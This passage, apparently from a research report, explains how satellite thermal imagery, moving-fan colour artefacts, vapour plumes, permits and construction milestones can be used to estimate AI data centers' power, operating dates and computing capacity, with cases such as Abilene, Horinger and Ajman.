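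Analysts can use grid records to separate a data center's power supply from its neighbours'. MLGW and TVA require an engineering study for any new load of 5 MW or more, and MLGW's public updates showed how much power each Colossus site was receiving.

But records can mislead when nobody checks them against images. Before xAI made a final request for the Colossus 2 site, it and MLGW had discussed grid connections ranging from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. Any of those figures would have overstated the supply in July 2025 by a factor of at least 500. Permits also describe plans, which owners change. In Memphis, the turbines ran for months before any permit existed, so aerial photographs were the better evidence. At Southaven, photographs couldn't show the capacities, but emails that SELC obtained through a public records request did.

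That combination depends on laws that many places lack. Publication of permits varies even among American local governments, and Epoch finds that it varies more between countries. Without such records, an analyst can still count turbines and match them to models in manufacturers' catalogues, which might give an estimate as good as the one for Southaven. Substations are harder to assess because the analyst may not know their voltage, spare capacity or other users. In China, the transformers are often under a roof as well, so the cables coming out may show little more than that the site has a grid connection.

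## Heat, vapour and moving fans as signs of operation

In March 2026, buildings 5 to 8 at Abilene had roofs and looked structurally complete, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) did not count them as running because their fit-out was still under way. It put the site's IT power at 421 MW, about half of the 824 MW the site had reached by December. Counting every roofed building as running would have roughly doubled the March estimate.

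A running data center gives off heat, and its cooling equipment has moving parts. Overhead imagery can show both, though it is hard to estimate power from either.

### Mid-wave and long-wave images

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces emit more. Thermal cameras record this radiation, so they work at night. A surface at 300 K (27°C) emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres (µm), nearly 20 times the wavelength of green light.

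Gases in the air absorb many infrared wavelengths, so satellites use two ranges that clear air mostly transmits: mid-wave (about 3 to 5 µm) and long-wave (about 8 to 14 µm). At everyday temperatures the long-wave signal is much stronger. A 300 K surface emits about 38% of its radiation between 8 and 14 µm and only about 1% between 3.7 and 4.95 µm. But mid-wave emission rises faster with temperature. Warming the surface by 1 K raises its emission by about 3.6% at 4.5 µm and 1.6% at 10 µm.

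Mid-wave images can also be sharper than long-wave ones, because the diffraction limit grows in proportion to the wavelength. From 500 km, the 1.1 m mirror that resolves about 0.3 m in green light would resolve 2.5 m at 4.5 µm and 6.1 m at 11 µm. Even that telescope couldn't distinguish the individual small fans on a chiller by their heat.

Landsat 8, a US government satellite with free images, has a thermal resolution of 100 m. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) contrasts it with HotSat-2, a commercial satellite from the British company SatVu that takes mid-wave infrared images at 3.5 m. If a row of chillers covers 1,000 square metres, is 10 K warmer than the ground and falls within one Landsat pixel, it raises that pixel's average temperature by only about 1 K. Gravel and grass can differ by more than that. In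 a HotSat-2 image, the same row covers about 80 pixels and should stand out as a warm stripe, though a single chiller 2.5 m wide would still be narrower than one pixel.

Teague and colleagues, who assessed whether satellites could detect heat from underwater data centers, note that HotSat-2 lacks the two channels, near 11 and 12 µm, needed to measure the absolute temperature of the sea surface. The difference between these channels is used to correct for water vapour in the air. Their absence matters less on land, where an analyst can compare a hall with an idle neighbouring hall in the same image, because the satellite sees both through nearly the same air.

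### What SatVu has published

SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, failed in 2023 about six months into its mission, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database lists it as operational (*HOTSAT-2*). Commercial service began in late June, as SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported. In December SatVu released the first images from a third satellite, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026).

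*SatVu*, a catalogue page from the reseller UP42, shows a HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene. One scene covers 4.5 by 3.5 km, enough for the whole Abilene site. The basic product can be up to 200 m out of position, so an analyst has to match building shapes before deciding which building is warm. The page doesn't compare the image with the site's actual power use.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026) advertises "go-live detection", often days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu had no working satellite when it published this. It also says the service works regardless of weather, but clouds block the mid-wave infrared radiation that SatVu's camera records, and UP42 lists cloud cover among the limitations on orders. These wavelengths don't pass through a roof either, so the camera records only the temperature of outside surfaces. Yet in Payload's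 *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, a SatVu executive says thermal images let customers see "what is happening underneath the structure".

SatVu's main data-center example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. In December 2025, the company presented it as showing "near-real-time activity" (SatVu, 2025), but HotSat-1 had most likely taken it in 2023, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The image may well show which parts of the mine were running when it was taken, but SatVu could not have used it to detect a recent change.

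An oil refinery in Cuba provides better evidence. HotSat-2 imaged it on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). This supports the claim that the satellite can detect industrial activity before an official statement. However, refinery furnaces are hundreds of degrees hotter than a chiller, and a success chosen by the vendor does not show how often the method fails.

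Aircraft and drones can get close enough to examine individual machines. Thermal photographs from an aircraft were decisive in Memphis partly because gas turbines run so hot. A metal stack at 700 K radiates about 30 times as much per square metre as concrete at 300 K. At Abilene, SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* concluded from a thermal drone survey that the first two units were operational. SynMax sells this service and says it provides insights that satellite images can't. Epoch AI also sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to decide whether a site is running.

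### A warm roof and a 100 MW load

The extra power that a warm surface radiates, compared with cooler surroundings, is

extra radiation = emissivity × σ × (T₁⁴ − T₂⁴)

where T₁ and T₂ are the two temperatures in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. Emissivity is the surface's emission as a fraction of the theoretical maximum. For a perfect emitter at 305 K in surroundings at 300 K:

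5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (305⁴ − 300⁴) = 31 W/m²

Warming a 100,000 m² roof by 5 K makes it radiate about 3 MW more. If the building has a load of 100 MW, about 97% of the heat leaves in other ways, mostly in the air or vapour that the cooling equipment blows out.

Even a 5 K difference probably overstates how much a data hall warms its roof. Suppose the hall is 20 K warmer than the outside air and its insulated roof passes 0.25 watts per square metre for each degree of difference. The roof then loses 5 W/m². Radiation and a light breeze together remove about 16 W/m² for each degree that the surface is above its surroundings, so the roof is only about 0.3 K warmer. That figure stays about the same whether the computers draw 20 MW or 100 MW, provided the cooling system holds the room at the same temperature. The cooling equipment is therefore a better place to look for signs of operation.

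But the temperature of the cooling equipment is also a poor measure of power. The heat that a dry cooler removes is

heat = airflow × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

If the load halves and the controller halves the airflow, the air still warms by the same amount, so the coil looks equally hot. The warm air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths the satellite uses. Cooling towers are even more misleading, because evaporation can make a tower look cooler than the sunlit concrete around it, or than a dry cooler that removes much less heat.

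Transformers may be a better guide to load. The heat in their windings grows with the square of the current, so a transformer at half load produces a quarter as much winding heat as at full load. Transformers release this heat through painted metal radiators, whose emissivity is fairly steady. But a transformer 8 m long spans only two or three HotSat-2 pixels, its cooling fans may switch on as it warms, and it gives off some heat even with no load connected. Thermal images might therefore distinguish loaded transformers in a yard from idle ones, but would be less reliable for estimating their load in megawatts.

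### Sun, wind and shiny metal

Direct sun delivers about 1,000 W/m². A pale roof that absorbs 30% of it takes in 300 W/m², almost ten times the 31 W/m² in the example. Some sunlight also reflects into the camera, particularly at the shorter mid-wave wavelengths. That is probably why HotSat-2 uses only 4.325 to 4.95 µm by day and extends down to 3.7 µm at night.

Night images avoid the reflections but still show stored heat. The satellite passes over a site near noon and near midnight, and at midnight concrete and asphalt may still be releasing warmth from the afternoon. *SatVu’s HotSat-2 Commercial Operations Begin* (Martin, 2026) describes a night image of Riyadh in which roads glow because they stored heat during the day. Images taken just before dawn would suit data centers better, because these surfaces would have had longer to cool.

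Wind also changes the reading. A surface that loses 80 W/m² might be about 7 K warmer than its surroundings in still air and 3 K warmer in a strong breeze. In images from two different nights, a site could therefore appear to have halved its load when only the wind had changed.

Emissivity causes a different kind of error. Paint, concrete and most roofing emit more than 90% of the theoretical maximum, but bare metal may emit less than 20% and mostly reflect the cold sky, so a hot steel duct can look colder than the ground. For ordinary materials, an emissivity error of 5% shifts a mid-wave temperature estimate by about 1.4 K. Comparing the same surface over several nights removes most of this error, unless the surface is repainted.

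A proper calibration would compare many thermal images of one site with its metered power, weather records and the state of its fans. Neither SatVu's articles nor Epoch's methodology includes such a comparison. Until one exists, analysts can use thermal images to say that a building is running, but not whether it is drawing 50 MW or 80 MW.

### Why moving fans look coloured

Ordinary daylight images can also show that cooling equipment is running. Many high-resolution satellites have a separate row of detectors for each colour. *Traffic Flow Estimation from Single Satellite Images* explains that, as the satellite moves, each row passes over the same point on the ground at a slightly different time. When software overlays the colours, buildings line up, but anything that moved in the meantime appears in a different place in each colour.

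*Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) shows the effect in a Planet image of San Diego. An aeroplane at the airport appears three times, each in a different colour. Boats move too slowly for their coloured copies to separate, so they appear with a green leading edge, a red middle and a blue trailing edge. A companion paper, subtitled *Verification*, calculates a delay of about 0.39 seconds between adjacent colours on the satellite's sensor.

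A spinning fan can produce coloured patches in a satellite image because the satellite records different colours at slightly different times. The American satellite WorldView-2 records neighbouring colours on the same detector array 0.008 seconds apart. In that time, a 5.5 m cooling-tower fan turning 150 times a minute rotates 7 degrees, and its blade tips move 35 cm. Yellow and red are on different arrays and are recorded about 0.32 seconds apart, long enough for the fan to make four-fifths of a full turn. The combined image has a coloured patch wherever there was a blade when one colour was recorded and a dark gap when the next was. A stationary fan looks grey or black, like the equipment around it.

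This method works best on large fans, because satellites record colour at lower resolution than black and white. WorldView-3 has 42,500 pixels across its black-and-white array and 10,651 for each colour, according to Apollo Mapping, so a colour pixel is about four times as wide. When a black-and-white pixel is 31 cm wide, a colour pixel is 1.24 m wide. A 5.5 m tower fan spans more than four colour pixels, while a 1 m chiller fan doesn't fill one.

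Coloured fans are strong evidence that the fans are turning. Grey fans are weaker evidence that a building is idle, because an operator can switch some fans off on a cool day or under a light load. Turning fans also don't prove that the building contains working computers. Wind occasionally turns an idle fan, and builders commonly test a new cooling plant with electric heaters, called load banks, before the servers arrive. Such a test would turn the fans and warm the coils much as a real load would, though it should last days or weeks instead of months.

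### Vapour, cars and cranes at Horinger

Another sign of operation is the white plume that forms above cooling towers in cold weather. The air leaving a tower is warm and nearly saturated with water. If it leaves at 25°C carrying 20 grams of vapour per kilogram and mixes with an equal amount of saturated air at 0°C, which carries about 4 grams, the mixture is at 12.5°C and contains 12 grams per kilogram. Air at that temperature can hold only about 9 grams, so the excess condenses into a visible plume. The same tower may produce no plume on a hot, dry day, and dry coolers never produce one.

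Epoch's researchers used all these signs at the Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where they had no local permit database like those in Texas or Mississippi. The table gives the dates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which divides the AI buildings between a West Zone and a South Zone.

| Building | Last recorded state before that date | Evidence for the date | Operational from | IT power added |
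|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Structurally complete, 24 February 2025 | Coloured artefacts on some tower fans | 11 June 2025 | 42 MW |
| 4 (South) | Towers added but crane overhead and no vapour, 5 March 2026 | Coloured artefacts, parked cars | 12 May 2026 | 45 MW |
| 5 (South) | Almost structurally complete, 12 May 2026 | Coloured artefacts, finished structure | 18 August 2026 | 83 MW |
| 2 (West) | Minimal construction activity by 18 August 2026 | Local government notice of completion, plus three months | 22 December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW |
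| 6 (South) | Under construction, August 2026 | Construction times of similar buildings | 17 February 2028 (estimate) | 135 MW |

The observations from 5 March 2026 are the most persuasive, because Building 1 was a control for Building 4. Vapour was visible above some of Building 1's towers that day, so the weather was cold enough for plumes to form, but there was none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. Epoch concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. Without Building 1, dry air alone could have explained the missing vapour.

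Parked cars help in combination with other signs. Alone, they could indicate either construction or operation, since a construction site can have thousands of workers and a finished data center still needs some, though far fewer. At Building 4, the cars were between the hall and the generator enclosure. At Meta's Eagle Mountain site in Utah, they were at the building entrances, and Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* calls them, together with coloured artefacts on many fans, "strong evidence" that two buildings were operational. Early in construction, it is easy to tell that a site is not yet operating. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed 0 MW because the site had no completed roofs and no sign of active cooling.

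The first three dates in the table are image dates, so the buildings may have started operating earlier. Building 1 could have started at any time in the 107 days after Epoch recorded it as structurally complete. Building 5 was last seen unfinished 98 days before it was first seen running.

Epoch also adds a building's whole estimated capacity at once. The campus total rose from 87 to 170 MW when researchers saw coloured artefacts on some of Building 5's fans. The artefacts show that the cooling was on, but the added 83 MW comes largely from a separate estimate of what the equipment could handle, and the building may have been only partly full of servers in August. The date for Building 2 is based on the assumption that installing its servers takes three months after the paperwork, so a new image of moving fans or winter vapour would be a useful check.

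### Use, workload and customer

These signs don't show a site's utilisation, the share of its computing capacity in use. If Horinger follows Epoch's general rule that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity, its 170 MW of IT power would mean average use of about 102–136 MW, and its towers would look much the same at either end of that range.

An observer can't tell from heat whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions, because a watt of electricity becomes a watt of heat either way. Training can make thousands of chips speed up and pause together within seconds, but the cooling water smooths out the resulting changes in heat. If a site's load jumps by 50 MW for five seconds and its pipes hold 1,000 tonnes of water, the water warms by only 0.06 K. A satellite that takes one picture at noon and another at midnight would also miss such a short jump.

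A daily cycle in a data center's heat may not show whether it is serving users or training models. Serving users might create more work when people are awake, but outside temperature also follows a daily cycle, and an operator can fill quiet hours with training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it as difficult to classify chips' activity from outside measures such as power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspector. A satellite's thermal image contains much less information than a power meter's record.

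The customer is just as hard to identify. AI companies rent computing from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch notes that the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. Epoch names Huawei as the owner of the chips at Horinger, but the fans would turn the same way whether Huawei were training its own models or renting the whole campus to someone else.

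## Tracking construction and forecasting completion dates

Turning fans and winter vapour appear only at the end of a project, often long after its owner announced an opening date. An analyst can judge whether that date is realistic much sooner, because builders work in roughly the same order everywhere and most steps are visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight steps: clearing the site, laying out the data halls, building the foundations, putting up the steel frame, roofing, cladding, installing the cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning, in which engineers test the finished systems.

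### The stages

Two Texas campuses intended for OpenAI illustrate the pace of construction. The developer Vantage is putting up ten buildings in Shackelford County, near Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* dates the start of clearing there to 1 August 2025. Steel was just going up on Building 1 on 18 January 2026, 170 days later, and roofing was under way by 14 April, 86 days after that. In Milam County, clearing began on 27 September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Crews had started small sections of foundation by 4 January, and the first building had some steel and part of a roof by 23 March.

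The durations in the table come from a few projects and are rough.

| Stage | Resolution that suffices | Typical time | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | 10 m | 1–6 months before the first structure | Size of the site, but hardly its opening date |
| Layout and foundations | 3 m for outlines, 50 cm for detail | 2–3 months, overlapping with the stages on either side | Number and size of the halls |
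| Steel framing | 50 cm | About 3 months before roofing starts | Operation in a little over a year |
| Roofing | 10 m | Overlaps with framing | First operation about 5 months after the roof is finished |
| Cladding | 50 cm, preferably at an angle | Overlaps with roofing | Little, except that indoor work can go ahead in any weather |
| Cooling, generators, substation | 30–50 cm | 4–5 months for one 50 MW building | How much power the site could soon use |
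| Commissioning | Mostly hidden | Up to 6 months, including the last indoor work | The opening itself |

Land clearing is a weak guide to timing because it costs little compared with the building, so an owner can clear a field and then wait. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, a marketing post from April 2026, gives dates for several projects. The first structure appeared 31 days after the clearing date at one project and 181 days after it at another.

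It is worth getting a high-resolution image of the foundations, because they can show details that the roof will later hide. FAS suggests that an analyst might use them to work out how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

### From dated images to a forecast

The basic forecast is an addition:

expected opening = date of a visible milestone + time that comparable sites took from that milestone

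Estimates of how long a data center takes to build start from different milestones, so they can differ widely and all be correct. FAS gives 18 to 30 months from the first concept for most data centers. The data company Sightline Climate gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), puts the time from buying land to delivery at more than four years in some cases.

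SynMax bases its forecasts on the dates when it first saw cleared land and a first structure at earlier projects. In its published examples, three units had first structures on 13 November 2025, 3 March 2026 and 24 March 2026. Their median forecast opening dates are 31 December 2026, 20 April 2027 and 11 May 2027, each exactly 413 days after the first structure. Once a structure is up, the model apparently does not adjust for how fast that particular crew is working. For a project with cleared land and no structure, the median forecast is 639 days after clearing.

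A forecast given as a single date doesn't show how far off it might be. In an invented example, images show a roof still open on 1 March and closed on 10 April, and nine comparable buildings took 110, 125, 135, 145, 150, 170, 200, 240 and 320 days from a closed roof to first operation. The median is 150 days, and counting from 21 March, midway between the two images, gives a forecast of 18 August.

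For the interval, the analyst can use the shortest and longest of the nine. If the new building is of the same kind, its duration is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are put in order. The chance that it falls between the old extremes is therefore

(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

where n is the number of comparable buildings. With nine, that is 80%. The earliest date is 110 days after 1 March, or 19 June, and the latest is 320 days after 10 April, or 24 February of the next year. The interval extends 60 days before the median and 190 days after it, because construction can run very late but can't run very early.

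The forecast should also change as time passes. If the building is still idle on 1 October, 194 days after the assumed roof date, six of the nine comparisons no longer apply. The median of the other three is 240 days, which gives a forecast of 16 November.

Forecasts of this kind tend to be optimistic, because the comparisons are usually finished sites. A project that stopped halfway never supplies a duration.

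Different milestones can give very different completion dates for the same building. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and postpones the date if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. If Shackelford's Building 1 had its full roof by mid-May 2026, that rule would give mid-October 2026. SynMax's 413 days from first steel would give 7 March 2027. Epoch AI forecasts 15 August 2027, because a Texas state filing lists 15 February 2027 as the end of construction and Epoch adds six months for installation and commissioning. The filing is probably the best of the three guides, since it is specific to this building.

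Epoch AI first estimated that the Milam site would reach a gigawatt of power around 1 January 2028, based on a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to that capacity. It then moved the date to the end of 2028, reasoning that delays are more likely than speedups and that the comparison data is still unproven. The extra year is a judgement, and Epoch gives no uncertainty interval for the forecast.

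Even a rough comparison with similar sites can show that a planned completion date is implausible. The developer Fermi planned to bring about 1.1 GW online in Texas by the end of 2026. In April, Cleanview estimated that Fermi's first buildings would open in May 2027 if the company signed a main tenant that month and kept pace with similarly large sites. Fermi had already told investors that it would miss its target, according to Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026).

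### Announcements and images at Ajman

FAS checked a developer's announcements against satellite images in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024 Khazna, the largest data-center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square metres. Khazna said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. A sharper image from 3 May, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards at the site.

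Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete, but satellite images strongly suggest that they were not. In an image from 3 April, the foundations were unfinished and a large area to the east was bare ground. Eighteen days was hardly enough time to finish both the foundations and the steel. In May and June, crews were covering a dark base layer with paler material, probably concrete slabs. On 22 August, the metal frames were nearly complete, but the eastern end of the main building still had exposed foundations.

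If "steel structures" meant those frames, the announcement was at least four months early. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else. Steel that a factory had finished but not delivered, for example, wouldn't appear in a picture of the site.

Khazna also delayed its opening. In October 2024 it promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 for the "initial project phase", at least 15 months later. The delay is longer if that phase covers only part of the site. Adding FAS's 18 to 30 months to the groundbreaking date gives a forecast opening between April 2026 and April 2027, a range that includes the revised date. On 13 November 2025, six weeks after the original deadline, the visible progress was still on the roof.

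Ajman is one well-documented site, so it can't show how often developers exaggerate.

### The 40% estimate

The Financial Times reported on 16 April 2026 that almost 40% of US data-center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, based on SynMax's data (PYMNTS, *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*). The estimate covered projects due in 2026, and a delay meant missing the deadline by more than three months (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*).

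The indicators were milestones such as cleared land and foundations. Tom's Hardware describes a further check against company statements, permits and interviews. SynMax, however, advertises that its analysis uses no permits, interviews or inside access, so the newspaper may have done the checking. Neither account gives the number of projects in the sample, so 40% could mean 8 of 20 or 80 of 200. The accounts also don't explain whether a 50 MW building counted as much as a gigawatt campus.

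Shackelford and Milam were the two named examples. According to Tom's Hardware, images of Shackelford in early April showed six cleared plots, only one with signs of development. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At Milam, it saw a single building under construction. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, which is developing Milam, denied any delay.

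Part of the dispute was about what the companies had promised. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the entire Shackelford campus. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published the day after the newspaper's story, Vantage's date of late 2026 applied only to the first building and meant handing it over finished to the tenant. The tenant would still have to make it fully operational, so a developer could meet that date months before any computers were running. Epoch's image from 14 April shows steel framing on three buildings, so either construction had progressed since SynMax's count or SynMax had undercounted.

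By December, SynMax's doubts about Shackelford looked reasonable. According to the state filing, construction on Building 1 ends in February 2027. Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter on 20 November that construction was well under way and that Texas had just approved 620 gas engines for the site, with 2,582 MW of capacity. An earlier permit for 709 MW covered less than half of the campus's needs, though it would have been more than enough for one building using about 200 MW.

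In April, Epoch AI cited filings that had the first building at Milam due by October. Epoch's July update listed no power online but relied on an image from March, so it doesn't show whether SB Energy met the date. OpenAI's denial also cited rapid progress at Abilene, and capacity there did roughly double between March and December.

It is too early to score the 40% as a whole, because a project due on 31 December 2026 can't be more than three months late until April 2027.

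Estimates of delays depend heavily on the list of projects. According to Axios, Sightline Climate warned in February that up to half of the world's data-center projects due in 2026 could be delayed, partly because as much as 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no signs of construction. It expected about 12 GW in the United States in 2026 but counted only 5 GW under construction. News outlets turned this into a claim that half of American capacity faced delay or cancellation.

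Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. They argued that many of the supposedly delayed projects were announcements by inexperienced developers with no financing or equipment on order, and that a careful forecaster would never have expected them in 2026. One company had advertised a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images showed no work. SemiAnalysis' forecast for the year had changed by about 1% for the cloud companies' own buildings and by less than 5% for rented ones. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, which could be wrong even though it has been stable. But SemiAnalysis' objection to counting speculative announcements would apply equally to SynMax's 40% if SynMax's list included them.

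### The pause at Fairwater

Build times from other sites can't predict whether an owner will stop work. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, construction of the second phase paused in January 2025, and Epoch AI took this as a sign that the phase would take longer than planned. Microsoft told Wisconsin Public Radio that the first phase was still on track (*Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*). It said it wanted to review the project's scope and the effect of "recent changes in technology" on the design, according to Data Center Dynamics (*Microsoft pauses construction on part of data center site in Mount Pleasant*). An idle site would look the same in an image whether the owner was reviewing the design or had run out of money.

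Work later resumed. Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant* describes the second phase as a 115-acre plot west of the first building, with production due to start in 2027. Lehr's *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (2026) reported in June that the second data center was under construction and due by 2028.

Frequent images would reveal such a pause sooner. SynMax has announced a weekly score for each project, from 0 for no visible progress to 2 for significant progress. Several zeros in a row would be a clear warning at the steel stage, but after the roof is on they may only mean that crews are working indoors.

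At the first Fairwater building, more than six months passed between the appearance of the outdoor equipment and the first use of the equipment inside. Clearing began in July 2023, and Epoch AI recorded cooling and backup equipment on 26 September 2025. Workers started bringing equipment online only in April 2026, according to Lehr, and the building was fully operational by June.

### Work that images miss

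Prefabrication can make the exterior even more misleading. In Vineland, New Jersey, the developer DataOne is building a 300 MW campus for the cloud company Nebius. DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months by using precast materials and factory-made parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the shell went up fast but the mechanical and electrical work took far longer. In September 2025 an executive said delivery was imminent, but images showed chillers for only 25 MW. Crews were still installing the second batch on 15 December. SemiAnalysis estimates that the building was complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months. An analyst who expected the rest to go as quickly as the shell would have forecast completion months too early.

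Even the chillers may have been misleading. SemiAnalysis counted about 25 MW as energised in mid-December. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a thermal drone survey of what appears to be the same building. Cooling units covered the whole roof, but all of them were cold, and SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. The flight probably came after mid-December, because the full set of units was in place, so the two findings are hard to reconcile.

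Missing equipment is stronger evidence of a delay than installed equipment is of completion. The data-center operator Core Scientific had promised the cloud company CoreWeave 250 MW across several sites by the end of 2025. An image from 29 October showed multiple buildings without chillers at its campus in Denton, Texas, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that Core Scientific would miss the deadline. One cause of the delays, an infrastructure redesign forced by problems with Nvidia's GB200 systems, was not visible from above. Late chips can also leave a finished hall empty without any change to its exterior.

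Waiting for power can also delay a site whose buildings seem to be on schedule. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. The site needs a new gas pipeline, but the state had refused in March to let it cross state land, and federal regulators had opened a full review of the route in May. Knuhtsen and colleagues therefore expect first power in 2029. In its September update, Epoch AI still projected millions of H100e there for the fourth quarter of 2028. Images of the pipeline route might settle that disagreement where images of the foundations can't, because crews laying pipe leave a long strip of disturbed soil.

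Some builders skip stages. Meta has put AI servers in large tents, which need no steel-framed hall. Factory-built modules can arrive with much of their cooling and electrical equipment already installed, so a stage that normally takes months might start and finish between two images. Forecasting completion of such a site requires comparing it with others built the same way. If there are only three comparable sites, the range from the shortest to the longest construction time has a 50% chance of containing the next site's.

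## From megawatts to chips: how far the physical site limits compute

Suppose an analyst has worked out that a finished data center has 100 MW of IT power. To turn that into computing capacity, the analyst also needs to know how much power each chip takes and how fast it runs, and neither is visible from outside. Epoch AI uses this formula:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

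Chip power is the maximum draw in the manufacturer's specifications. The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, and the IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14 for every type of chip, covers switches and other equipment outside the servers. The number of chips then gives the computing capacity:

H100e = chip quantity × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI takes the server overhead from data sheets. For other servers, it combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74, based on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Google, Amazon and Huawei build their servers differently, so their real factors could be higher or lower. For example, Epoch reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks. It probably needs more networking equipment per chip. If its factor were 2.1, a building would hold 17% fewer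 chips than the formula gives.

### A 100 MW example

Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 NVL72 give 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for the rack, or 10 × 10¹⁵ for each GPU. But that speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and most training doesn't use it. Without it the peak is half as high, 5 × 10¹⁵. Each GPU can draw 1,200 W. For 100 MW of IT power:

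100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) = 47,900 chips

47,900 × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second

2.4 × 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = 121,000 H100e

An analyst who forgot to halve the speed would get 242,000. Misreading a reported chip count can also cause a twofold error. A "GB200" is strictly a pair of GPUs on one board, so 50,000 GB200s should mean 100,000 GPUs, but in Epoch AI's experience, people who quote such a number usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

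The same 100 MW supports much less computing capacity if the chips are H100s. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip including its share of the server's power. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 1.48 kW, so the building would hold 67,500 H100s. Its power supply and cooling load could be the same as those of the building with 121,000 H100e.

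Analysts can also run the formula backwards, calculating IT power from the number of chips a company says it has installed. Epoch trusts this result more than one based on cooling equipment. In an early note on Colossus 2, quoted by 404 Media, Epoch put the number of GB200 GPUs in operation at 110,000, which would need about 230 MW. The image behind the note showed gas turbines that looked connected, with little construction around them. The number and model of the chips came from Elon Musk's posts.

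### Compute per megawatt

Dividing computing capacity by IT power shows how much the choice of chip matters. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for Omaha, Horinger and the four large American sites, with those for the four American sites listed in late 2026.

| Site | Main chips | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
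| Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 1,210 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha | Four models of Google's TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 840 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon's Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |

New Carlisle has the most power of any site on Epoch's list but ranks third in computing capacity. Google's Pryor (North) site in Oklahoma ranks fifth in computing capacity, with 637,000 H100e, but isn't among the five largest by power. The fifth-largest site by power has 473 MW, so Pryor has at most that much, which means it has at least about 1,350 H100e per MW.

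The three Nvidia sites have nearly the same ratio, but this isn't evidence that the estimates are right. The worked example gives 1,210 H100e per MW for GB200s, so if an analyst assumes a site uses GB200s, its estimated ratio will be near that number whichever chips it actually has.

An analyst can use a site's power to set an upper limit on its computing capacity only if they know the most efficient chip the owner could have, because a more efficient chip raises that limit without any change at the site.

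The limit matters for an agreement that restricts computing speed. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal, one of those Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would prohibit speeds above 10²⁰ operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, the cap is about 50,500 H100e, which would take 42 MW of GB200s, 75 MW of H100s or 106 MW at Horinger's ratio. An inspector who measured a site's IT power at exactly 60 MW still wouldn't know whether it broke the rule.

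### Guessing the chip from its owner

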